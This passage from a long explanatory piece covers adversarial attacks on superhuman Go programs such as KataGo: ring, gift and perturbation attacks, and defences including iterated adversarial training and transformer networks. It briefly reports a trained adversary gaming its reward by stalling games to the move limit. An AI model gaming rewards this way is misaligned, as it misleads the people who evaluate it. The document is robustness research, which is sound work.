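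One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these same rules. The network receives each game's rules as part of its input, and the team had switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20% of the training games used this scoring, depending on which minor differences one ignores. One critic had argued that the attack worked only because the rules differed from those in training, but withdrew the claim after looking up the definitions.

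Other participants made a better objection, that positions like these may be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn them, and that search is there to catch what the network misses. When Wu tried to reproduce the attack, he found that the network was vulnerable without search, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. The researchers are right that the win is legitimate, and it shows that KataGo's network can be wildly wrong about a position. But it is weak evidence about KataGo as people use it, which is with search.

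The team patched the fault by hand so that later adversaries would not keep rediscovering it, as the project's web page *Pass attack* explains. Patched KataGo cannot pass while it has a legal move outside its own completely secure territory. It won all 1,000 games against the pass adversary and was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version.

The patch also created a weakness. In a standoff called seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. At the end of such a game, a player should pass. Patched KataGo has to play, so it fills one of its own last liberties and loses the group. The team trained an adversary, starting from an early KataGo network, that learned to set up these standoffs consistently. It lost to unpatched KataGo, so the attack worked only because of the patch.

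### A ring of stones

The team then repeated the attack against patched KataGo, again starting from a random network. The attack seemed to be failing for a long time, and the researchers considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had spare processors, and a few days later the win rate rose sharply. If they had cancelled the run, patched KataGo would have looked robust.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, analysed a typical game in which the adversary played White against patched KataGo with 1,600 visits:

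- **Opening.** White's first moves are poor. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90%, and a human professional with Black would agree that Black is well ahead.
- **Move 20.** White starts a small square group inside Black's area. By normal standards it is dead. Elsewhere White stays near the edges, and Black takes over the centre.
- **Move 74.** White begins to use the dead stones. Black's stones around them have formed a group that loops back and connects to itself, and over the next hundred moves or so White slowly surrounds this ring from outside.
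- **Move 189.** White closes the trap. One ordinary move by Black just before this would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin, and Pelrine thinks that someone who had played for only a few months might have found it.

The game went on for another 109 moves, and Black lost by 83.5 points.

Until move 189, KataGo, playing Black, had a won position in the usual sense, because correct play would have won. But the position was outside KataGo's basin of attraction against this opponent, because KataGo did not go on to play correctly. The empty board is usually outside the basin too, because the adversary can build the trap from the first move.

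| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These results are for KataGo without the patch, so they don't depend on any odd behaviour the patch introduced. Against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of games. The bottom row has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Even so, the adversary used only 600 visits, while 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

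Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. Most of the adversary's compute went to running KataGo with a lot of search in the later stages of training. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo.

The strategy wins or loses by large margins, because the adversary gives away most of the board to get the ring and has nothing left if the ring escapes. The game records on the project's *Cyclic attack* page include wins by 90 to 168 points against KataGo with 10 million visits, and losses by 128 and 283 points. Pelrine also studied ten of the adversary's losses, and in every one KataGo had built a ring or was one stone short of one. In four of them, the adversary missed a chance to capture it. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but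 mostly with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway, so it may have escaped by luck.

The adversary learned a different trick before it learned the ring. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo's strongest network, which was playing without search, in games where KataGo built a large group with few liberties and failed to save it. One of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks resisted this trick better than the strongest one did. Pelrine attributes this to the weak network's habit of making unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners do, since some of those moves happened to save the group. As KataGo got stronger, it played more efficiently and lost some of this accidental protection.

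### Why more search doesn't fix it

To see how much search KataGo would need to find a winning move, Pelrine took the last position in each of ten lost games from which it could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight. More search therefore helps a good deal, and these amounts are feasible.

Those games came from an earlier adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072, and its traps take more moves to play out. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape in games against low-search KataGo, and 8.4 moves after it in games that the final adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits. The two extra moves matter because each one multiplies the number of possible continuations. The team let KataGo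 search five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, using a billion visits for each, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

This is because a walk that stops before the capture ends with the ring still on the board, and the network estimates that KataGo is winning in that position. Thousands of such estimates agree, so nothing directs more of the search to the move that would save the ring.

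### The amateur who beats the adversary

Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points. The team put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games in a month and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

KataGo would easily beat any novice, so these games complete the non-transitive circle described earlier. The evidence is imperfect because the adversary's search still used KataGo's policy to predict its opponent's replies, even when the opponent was human. A better model of the human might have helped, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the adversary would have won many more games, because the attack did not transfer well even between different KataGo networks.

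Some specialists in games between several agents were unimpressed, since textbooks in their field already warn that plain self-play can leave a player exploitable. The team replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail. The two views are compatible, because the theory allows for such weaknesses but does not predict how easily they can be found in a program this strong.

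### Confident until the last move

KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game that it goes on to lose. This estimate typically drops sharply only about one move before the capture, long after the position has become impossible to save. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

Sometimes KataGo's estimate swings back and forth before its final drop. In one game described on the project's page *Game analysis*, it was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped for good at move 272. The ring was captured on the next move. An operator watching for falling confidence would have had either no useful warning or one that was repeatedly reversed when the estimate recovered.

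Wu has proposed an explanation in the comments on a forum post from early 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer lets a point on the board exchange information only with its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network can pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from the east, it passes four to the west. This works if the group branches like a tree, because no total comes back to where it started.

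In a ring of stones, the running total of liberties returns to its starting point, and nothing marks those liberties as already counted. If a ring of 20 stones has six liberties, the total would be six after 20 steps and twelve after a second lap. KataGo's network has enough layers for two laps, so a ring that is nearly out of liberties would then look very safe.

Avoiding the double count would take a more complicated method, and self-play does little to reward learning one. Wu estimated that large rings not already safe for other reasons turn up in fewer than one game in a thousand. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

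The post's writer wasn't fully convinced, because KataGo handles simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his theory. KataGo fails when there is a large ring, and editing the position to break the ring usually corrects the misjudgement, even when the inner group is still surrounded.

Wang and colleagues used a similar method to look for the fault inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that one position had a complete ring and the other did not, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same. They compared the network's activity in the two positions layer by layer. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels (maps of activity with one number for every point on the board) differed strongly across the whole board. They found no comparable difference in earlier layers.

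They also ran one ring position through two versions of KataGo, the original and a later one whose training included such positions, and the same channels stood out in both. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels no longer stood out.

This is good evidence that the channels respond specifically to rings, and that training on rings changes them. It doesn't show that the error starts in them. Larger differences between the two versions of KataGo begin to appear around layer 21, so layer 26 may only pass on a mistake from an earlier layer. The team suggested altering these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improves, which would be a stronger test than comparing them.

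### Other programs, and a human attacker

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are Go programs with the same general design as KataGo, and both are stronger than any human. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so both opponents kept making moves it had not predicted.

These rates are low, but a novice would normally win no games at all. One of the researchers pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250 in the world. Wu also gave test positions with rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo does. The win rates are therefore probably low because the attack is tailored to KataGo's play, and an adversary trained against Leela Zero would likely win much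 more often.

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. He makes a small group inside the program's area and lets the program surround it, which creates the ring. He then loosely surrounds the ring and closes in before the program defends, while keeping enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring wins the game.

He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096, according to the project's page *Human games*. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone else and then the strongest program available on the server. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

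Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many gaps at move 141, and the program could easily have saved itself but did not.

Other people have since beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. The weakness is therefore common to several networks, and the attack is a general idea that a person can adapt to a new game, not a memorised sequence of moves. In this it differs from the fixed routine that toppled the simulated runner. Trained opponents have also beaten copies of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows, though possibly in a different way.

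### Does KataGo deserve the word "superhuman"?

News of Pelrine's 14 wins spread in February 2023. In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took them as a sign that "superhuman" intelligence may not be what it seems, even in a limited domain. In the forum post that Wu commented on, the writer went further and argued that the best programs are not superhuman if strong amateurs can beat them.

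Some readers objected that Pelrine had only carried out a plan that a computer found using 7% to 14% of the compute that went into KataGo. Engadget also gave the machine part of the credit in its headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. The post's writer answered that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and nobody says the computer won. One reader replied that the comparison stops holding at some point, because someone who ran a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw would hardly deserve full credit for beating him.

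Who deserves the credit matters less for understanding KataGo than the writer's point that only another outstanding player could exploit whatever flaws Carlsen has, because the program that exploits KataGo plays like a novice.

Wu and Gleave both still use the word "superhuman", but they qualify it. In the 2024 *Scientific American* article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave says the team now prefers "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". By then, new adversaries had also beaten versions of KataGo that had defences against the cyclic attack.

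These qualifications are right, and the usual evidence that KataGo is "superhuman" supports only the qualified claim. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of results. ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four top professionals, an early KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and later versions of KataGo were stronger still. As they acknowledge, this assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat the people that opponent beats. The assumption works well for ordinary players but fails for the cyclic adversary, which would be rated above any human based on its games against KataGo but is ranked 17 kyu based on its games against people.

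## Three attempts to defend KataGo, and the attacks that followed

KataGo ought to be easier to defend than most trained agents, because an attacker can only make legal moves and beating strange opponents doesn't conflict with beating ordinary ones. The defence against the cyclic attack is also simple. The defender has to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring, which a Go player can explain to a novice in one sentence.

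In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already built one of them into its training. The team then re-attacked each defended network, either by training a new adversary against it or by training an old one further. All three networks lost to a re-attack, usually to another ring.

### What would count as robust

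A Go program can be robust in several senses, and Tseng and colleagues define three.

A program is *human-robust* if nobody could improve its results by handing a few of its moves to an ordinary competent player. An all-knowing observer chooses which moves to hand over, so the human doesn't have to foresee the program's blunders but must find the better move consistently and on purpose. This requirement excludes lucky habits, like the needless defensive moves that protected one of KataGo's earliest networks. The definition also excludes contrived opponents, such as one that resigns whenever it detects a human, because no program could be human-robust against them.

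*Training-compute robustness* is the price of an attack. Write $C(\alpha)$ for the compute needed to train an adversary $\alpha$, and $W(\alpha, \pi)$ for the fraction of games it wins against the victim $\pi$. Then

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\alpha}\,\{\,C(\alpha) : W(\alpha,\pi) \ge 1-p\,\},$$

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the victim. With $p = 0.5$, the adversary has to win half its games. Nobody can try every adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on $R_p$, and a cheaper attack may exist. The victim's own training cost is always one such limit, because repeating the whole training would produce an equal player that wins half the games. Tseng and colleagues therefore give the cost of each attack as a share of the victim's training compute, and an attack is interesting when that share is well below 100%.

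*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly a victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues let each victim play a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. If the victim needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, search corrects the fault poorly.

### Teaching KataGo with hand-made rings

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's games. KataGo then played both sides to the end, so its network learned which side wins from such positions. As Go players online found other ring shapes, the developers added those, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

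KataGo needed several hundred million training steps to reduce the original adversary's win rate to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against KataGo's May 2023 network, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on two later networks. The December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much training on these positions as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much. Both later networks are superhuman in ordinary play with only 64 visits.

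| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" (ring) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" (ring) | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | "Big" (ring) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
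| May 2024 | "Big" (ring) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The continuous adversary is named for its training, during which the team kept switching to KataGo's latest network over several months. It builds nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence left fewer ring positions that KataGo misjudges, so the adversary had to be more precise. Even if they are right, an adversary needs only one such position that it can steer the game into.

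### The gift attack

The team trained the gift adversary starting from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it learned the ring attack. They hoped this would lead to a new attack, and it did.

KataGo places two stones where the adversary can capture them, and the adversary does. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids in order to prevent endless loops. The adversary has arranged its stones so that, because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

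This mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules and its network receives a map of the moves those rules forbid. Giving away the stones would have gained nothing even without the superko rule.

At first, the adversary dragged games out to the 900-move limit, when the training software scored the board as it stood. Once 59% of games were ending this way, the team began counting them as losses for the adversary. The share fell to 22%, then to zero after the team made the penalty larger than that for an ordinary loss.

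The gift attack mostly stops working once KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could carry it out by hand against KataGo with one visit but failed at 256 and 512. The resulting loss always comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so a search that looks at the right part of the board will find it. The attack works only if KataGo searches there long enough to rate the gift as good but not long enough to find the consequences, which gets harder to achieve as the search grows. With a ring, by contrast, the losing move can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

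After the team told Wu about the attack, he found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift positions, so training on rings had not created this weakness.

### A larger ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0% over 200 games.

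The team then trained the 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, elongated ring, and won 56% of games against KataGo with 65,536 visits. Training the adversary, including all its predecessors, took 9% as much compute as training KataGo. An attacker who already had the 2023 adversary would need 0.7% as much. The adversary's win rate was still rising when the team stopped training.

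The larger ring also works on the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained for that network. KataGo was open to this ring before Wu patched the previous one, just as the retrained runner had probably been open to tripping all along. Pelrine also found the larger ring much easier to copy. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with the continuous adversary's method at 512 visits, but succeeded on his third attempt with the larger ring at 4,096 visits.

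### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the shapes that somebody has thought of, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process for their second defence. They took the 2022 network that the cyclic adversary had first beaten and trained it with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. When the network stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary against it, then trained the network against the new adversary, and so on for nine rounds.

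With 256 visits, each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, probably because their games stayed in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play terribly apart from the one attack they learned. With only four visits, it still often lost.

The fifth, sixth and eighth victims seemed robust at first because the adversaries trained against them did badly at 16 visits or more. The team had ended those attacks early to save compute. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, later beat all nine victims at 4,096 visits. Without the ninth round, these victims could have been judged robust only because the attacks on them were weak.

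The ninth adversary, with 26% as much training compute, won 59% of games against the ninth and final victim when the victim used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. The 59% would be weak evidence by itself, because practising against adversaries had made the victim slightly weaker in general, and KataGo's undefended 2022 network wins 66% against it when both use 4,096 visits. But that network is one of the strongest players in the world, while the adversary plays poorly, uses 600 visits, and wins only because the victim fails to save a ring of stones.

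Every adversary in the series used a ring. One put a very large group inside it. Others claimed an area first and let the victim invade, so that the invading stones closed the ring. The ninth used a tiny diamond of stones in the middle. A human would see these as the same trick and answer them the same way, but each victim had to learn them more or less separately.

### A new attacker for the final victim

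The ninth adversary had been trained alongside the victims, so Tseng and colleagues also trained one that had never played the first eight victims. Like the gift adversary, it started from an early version that had not yet learned ring attacks, and it still learned one during training.

Its method relies on a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a gap between them. The joint is normally a secure connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, its owner plays at the other. In a game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the victim makes its first joint on move 24 and two more on moves 28 and 52, and by move 102 they are part of a large ring. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut a joint. The victim makes the usual connecting reply, which fills its own last liberty but one, and loses the whole ring on the next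 move. It could have escaped by capturing one of the many adversary stones that were a move away from capture. (Go players call a stone in that situation "in atari", so the team named this the atari adversary.)

The atari adversary used 5% as much compute as the victim and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, which started from the original cyclic one and opens its games by passing, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

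Tseng and colleagues tested whether these two adversaries beat an opponent using 512 visits only because they use 600 themselves. With their search cut to 64 visits, they and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games. With no search at all, they won between 13% and 29%.

### A network that can see the whole board

A third defence is to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. Wu's theory is that the convolutional network miscounts the liberties of a ring. Every layer of a transformer can combine information from the whole board, not only from neighbouring points. If convolution causes the weakness, a transformer should judge rings correctly.

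Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, entirely by self-play. It learns Go more slowly than a convolutional network, but they estimate that it is just short of superhuman with 32,768 search visits. It reached ninth place on a public Go server and won two of three games against professionals. The loss came from a notoriously difficult opening, which the team asked the professional to avoid in the last game.

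The transformer loses to rings too. After further training against it, the cyclic adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Before that training, the adversary won 2.5% at 512 visits, about as often as it beats other programs it never trained against. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand when it used 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the defended networks to beat.

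The transformer's sixteen layers may be too few for it to evaluate a long ring correctly. If so, it should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter, but the adversary also beat it on a 13-by-13 board. The team then built an 11-by-11 position that contains a ring and is winning for Black. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the transformer's estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly.

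The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and stayed vulnerable as it got stronger. Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by the same method, and the adversary built for the transformer also beat this network. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of skill, which might mean transformers are slightly more robust.

This is the least impressive of the attacks in terms of training compute. Training the adversary and its predecessors took 4.7 times as much compute as training the transformer, which had a short training run, and the final stage alone took 73% of the transformer's compute. The attack still shows that the mistake doesn't require convolution, because the transformer made it without any.

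### A hybrid that does better

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They compared it with a purely convolutional network of the same depth, training both to imitate a million games by strong human players.

They then took 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had trapped KataGo and restarted each from a position where the ring already existed. Each network played 30 games from each position against the original adversary. The convolutional network lost 70% of them and ResTNet lost 24%. Detailed results in *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, show that ResTNet did better from all 24 positions, but the share of games it lost ranged from none to half, depending on the position.

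ResTNet also predicts more accurately who will end up owning the stones. The networks give each point a value between −1 (White's) and 1 (Black's), and the mean squared error on the ring positions was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Answering 0 everywhere would give an error of exactly 1, since the right answer is always −1 or 1. ResTNet therefore avoids the convolutional network's confident errors, but on average it is no more accurate than a network that always answers 0.

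The same design helped with ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board. ResTNet correctly predicted the outcome of 80% of them, and the convolutional network 59%. ResTNet also won more games against ordinary KataGo networks, so the protection did not make it weaker.

This is good evidence that the design helps a network recognise rings, but much weaker evidence of a defence, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and never adapted to ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked safe before the adversary adapted to it, losing 2.5% of games, but it lost 78% afterwards. ResTNet's test was harder because it had to start with the ring already in place, but the 24% result doesn't show how it would do against an adversary trained against it. The ResTNet paper says that its defence against other kinds of attack is uncertain and leaves new attacks for later work.

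### What the defences did achieve

Stopping a known attack took far less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195. If the number of possible attacks were limited, a defender who kept finding new ones and training against them might eventually stop them all.

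The defences also made some attacks harder. Search helps the defended networks against the gift, atari and passing adversaries about as much as it helps them against a copy of themselves. With 4,096 visits, the final victim from the nine rounds would rarely lose to the atari or passing adversary. The continuous, big and ninth adversaries remain a problem at that level, and the victim needs more search to beat them than to beat its own copy.

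The atari adversary's progress levelled off after 1,401 GPU-days, but this may not mean that its victim has little weakness left at high search, or that only a few kinds of ring still work there. The original cyclic adversary also seemed stuck for a long time before it suddenly improved. The ninth adversary, which trained against at most 512 visits, beats the atari adversary's victim in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

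An adversary's success depends heavily on its starting point. When the team trained an adversary from a copy of the 2022 network, it made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps, although an adversary that started as a random network had eventually learned to beat it. Gleave and colleagues saw the same result with the simulated humanoids. An attack's failure may therefore be due more to a bad starting point than to the strength of the defence.

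None of the defended networks is human-robust. An amateur who took over at the right moment could stop any of these attacks almost every time, by capturing the group inside the ring, declining to give away two stones, or not filling the ring's last liberty. The successful attacks on the two defences applied to KataGo itself used between 5% and 26% as much compute as training the victim. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage for now. That seems right, although defenders might be able to change this because each round takes them little compute.

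### Why rings are so hard to learn

The transformer's defeat shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution. Tseng and colleagues go further and take it as proof that convolution doesn't cause the weakness, but Wu's theory about counting could still be largely correct. Although a transformer can look at the whole board, it can also learn to add up liberties from neighbour to neighbour, and training will do little to replace that method if it works in nearly every game. Breaking the ring with one stone corrects the transformer's evaluation, just as it does KataGo's, as one would expect if both use a similar shortcut.

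The one cause they still suspect is self-play, which can leave a weakness in place, as it did with the simulated runner. When KataGo plays against itself, it has no incentive to build a trap around its opponent's ring if it too evaluates the ring as safe.

The convolutional network in the ResTNet experiment counts against this explanation, because it learned from human games rather than self-play and still misjudged rings badly. Some of its losses may reflect weak play from a difficult position, but its ownership predictions were wrong too. So a network can apparently have the weakness without self-play, as well as without convolution.

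These networks were all trained on games with very few large rings, which strong humans and KataGo rarely make. Too little variety in the training games is therefore a better explanation than convolution or self-play, though both may make matters worse. The network's design also matters to some extent, since ResTNet did much better than the convolutional network after training on the same games.

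Even so, rarity can't be the whole explanation. The final victim of the nine rounds had played 18% of its training games against opponents that build rings, and it still lost to new ones. Those opponents were not very varied, since each descended from the one before and all from the original cyclic adversary. But a human needs only one or two examples to understand the idea, while these networks learn to handle only the rings they have seen and close variants, so each round of training fixes only part of the weakness.

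Tseng and colleagues suggest developing more efficient ways to train adversaries, so that a defender can practise against many more of them, and better learning methods, so that it learns more from each. They also mention training against a population of opponents, as the developers of StarCraft II agents did, and using defences that keep learning while an attacker probes them. Continued learning would remove the attacker's main advantage, which is that the victim doesn't change.

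### KataGo since May 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. The team did not test those because its software couldn't yet run them.

No KataGo release from April 2025 to May 2026 lists a change aimed at rings. The notes for the release of 25 May, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers. We can learn little about the defence from these notes, because Wu's hand-made positions are part of the training games, not the software.

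One feature from October 2025 does relate to blind spots. If a user steps forward through a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, KataGo can now save that result, which makes its search much more likely to find the move when the user steps back to the earlier position. This could help someone studying a lost game see where the ring could have been saved. It won't help much during a game, when nobody is there to point KataGo to the right line, and it was off by default at release.

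By August 2026, KataGo had also released networks based on transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei adopted the strongest one, and its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports significantly stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The announcement reports no test against a cyclic adversary, and nobody seems to have published a new attack on these networks by early December 2026. They may well handle rings better than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, which was weaker and had never been trained on hand-made ring positions. But switching to a transformer did not remove the weakness in 2024, and greater strength in ordinary games has been a poor predictor of how well these programs handle rings.

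## Small changes to a board position, and trained opponents for other game programs

The attacks on KataGo play whole games, so they find only faults that an opponent can reach through play. A tester can also edit a position directly and check whether the program still finds the right move. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tested the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI this way.

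### Stones that should change nothing

Lan and colleagues added one or two stones to positions from 99 games played by professionals or by versions of AlphaGo. Each added stone had to be "meaningless", which means worth no more than a pass. A stone deep inside territory that one player already owns is usually meaningless. The team checked each altered position using KataGo with 800 visits, and kept it only if KataGo's estimate of the winning chance stayed within 10 percentage points of its estimate for the original.

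The added stones might confuse the examiner too, so it had to consider the move that was best in the original position, a hint the program under test did not get. The program failed if it played well in the original position but in the altered one chose a move that lowered its winning chance by at least 50 points, by the examiner's estimate. The old move also had to remain good after the change, and the new move had to be bad before it, so that a human could check the mistake by comparing the two.

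In one example, KataGo plays Black with 50 visits and has a move that kills a large white group. With two extra stones at the edge of the board, KataGo instead rescues four of its own stones and lets the white group live.

Each game offers about 600,000 altered positions, far too many for an examiner that searches 800 positions each time. Write $V$ for the examiner's estimate of the winning chance and $v$ for the program's, with $s$ the original position and $s'$ the altered one. Suppose the goal is to make the program's estimate wrong by at least 0.5. Then $|v(s') - V(s')| \ge 0.5$ and $|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1$, which together imply

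$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.4.$$

This check needs only one quick evaluation of $s'$ by the program and no examiner run on $s'$. It eliminates more than 99% of the candidates, and a similar shortcut works for wrong moves. The table shows how often the adversarial search made each program's network choose a losing move when playing without tree search.

| Program | Games with a failure, one stone | Games with a failure, one or two stones | Altered positions tried per game |
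|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 70% | 92% | 128,000 |
| Leela Zero | 92% | 97% | 17,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | 93% | 97% | 16,000 |
| CGI | 87% | 96% | 16,000 |

These percentages count games in which at least one alteration worked, and the search stopped once it found one. Dividing successes by attempts gives about one failure per 140,000 altered positions for KataGo and one per 17,000 for the others. A meaningless stone added at random would almost never cause a failure, even though nearly every game contains at least one that would.

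Search gives limited protection against the attack. On 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, the attack succeeded in all 19 when KataGo used 25 visits and in 13 when it used 50. Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm all the wrong moves made by networks without search, but only 70% of those made by programs that searched, so the claim that even a beginner would see the mistake is weaker for those programs.

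In 20 games generated so that one player was far weaker than the other, adding a single stone never made KataGo's network choose a losing move. One bad move usually can't lose a game that is nearly won, so these failures occur mostly in close games.

### A past the program would not have chosen

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones are recorded as the latest moves. The record therefore implies that KataGo has just wasted a turn, which it would not have done. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves would not need altered positions, because it could make KataGo resign.

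In a real game, an opponent can play a distracting stone at the edge of the board only after KataGo has had a chance to make the urgent move. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to guide a program into the positions they found.

Their follow-up suggests that the false history causes many of the failures. In the example above, KataGo's network finds the killing move without search when the record lists a nearby white stone as the last move. The network apparently uses the last move as a clue to which part of the board matters. Averaging its policy over two versions of the record, with different last moves, cut the success rate of one-stone attacks on the AlphaGo Zero games from 84% to 58%, and of attacks with up to two stones from 100% to 89%. Since most of the attacks with up to two stones still worked, the last move can't fully explain the failures.

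The test still shows that positions outside KataGo's basin lie within a stone or two of ordinary ones, at least when KataGo searches little, but it doesn't show that play leads to them. The finding matters more for people who use Go programs to review amateur games, where wasted moves are common. The attack worked about as well on amateur games from a public server as on professional ones.

A trained adversary would miss most of these faults because it can't reach them. But Lan's method can't find mistakes that the examiner shares. KataGo misjudges rings of stones even with a million visits, so an examiner with 800 visits would generally make the same mistake and record no error.

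### One position, two evaluations

The same problem is worse in chess, because nobody can say with authority that a top program has misjudged a complicated position. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) avoid the need for a judge by comparing the program's evaluations with each other. If two positions must have the same value and the program gives them different values, at least one of its evaluations is wrong.

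They ran four checks on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level, with 400 positions of search per evaluation:

- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** Swapping the two sides' positions gives the player to move exactly the same prospects.
- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the value.
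- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that the program itself considers best should hardly change its evaluation.

Leela's evaluations range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw, so a difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

| Check | Positions tested | Differences above 0.25 | Differences above 0.5 |
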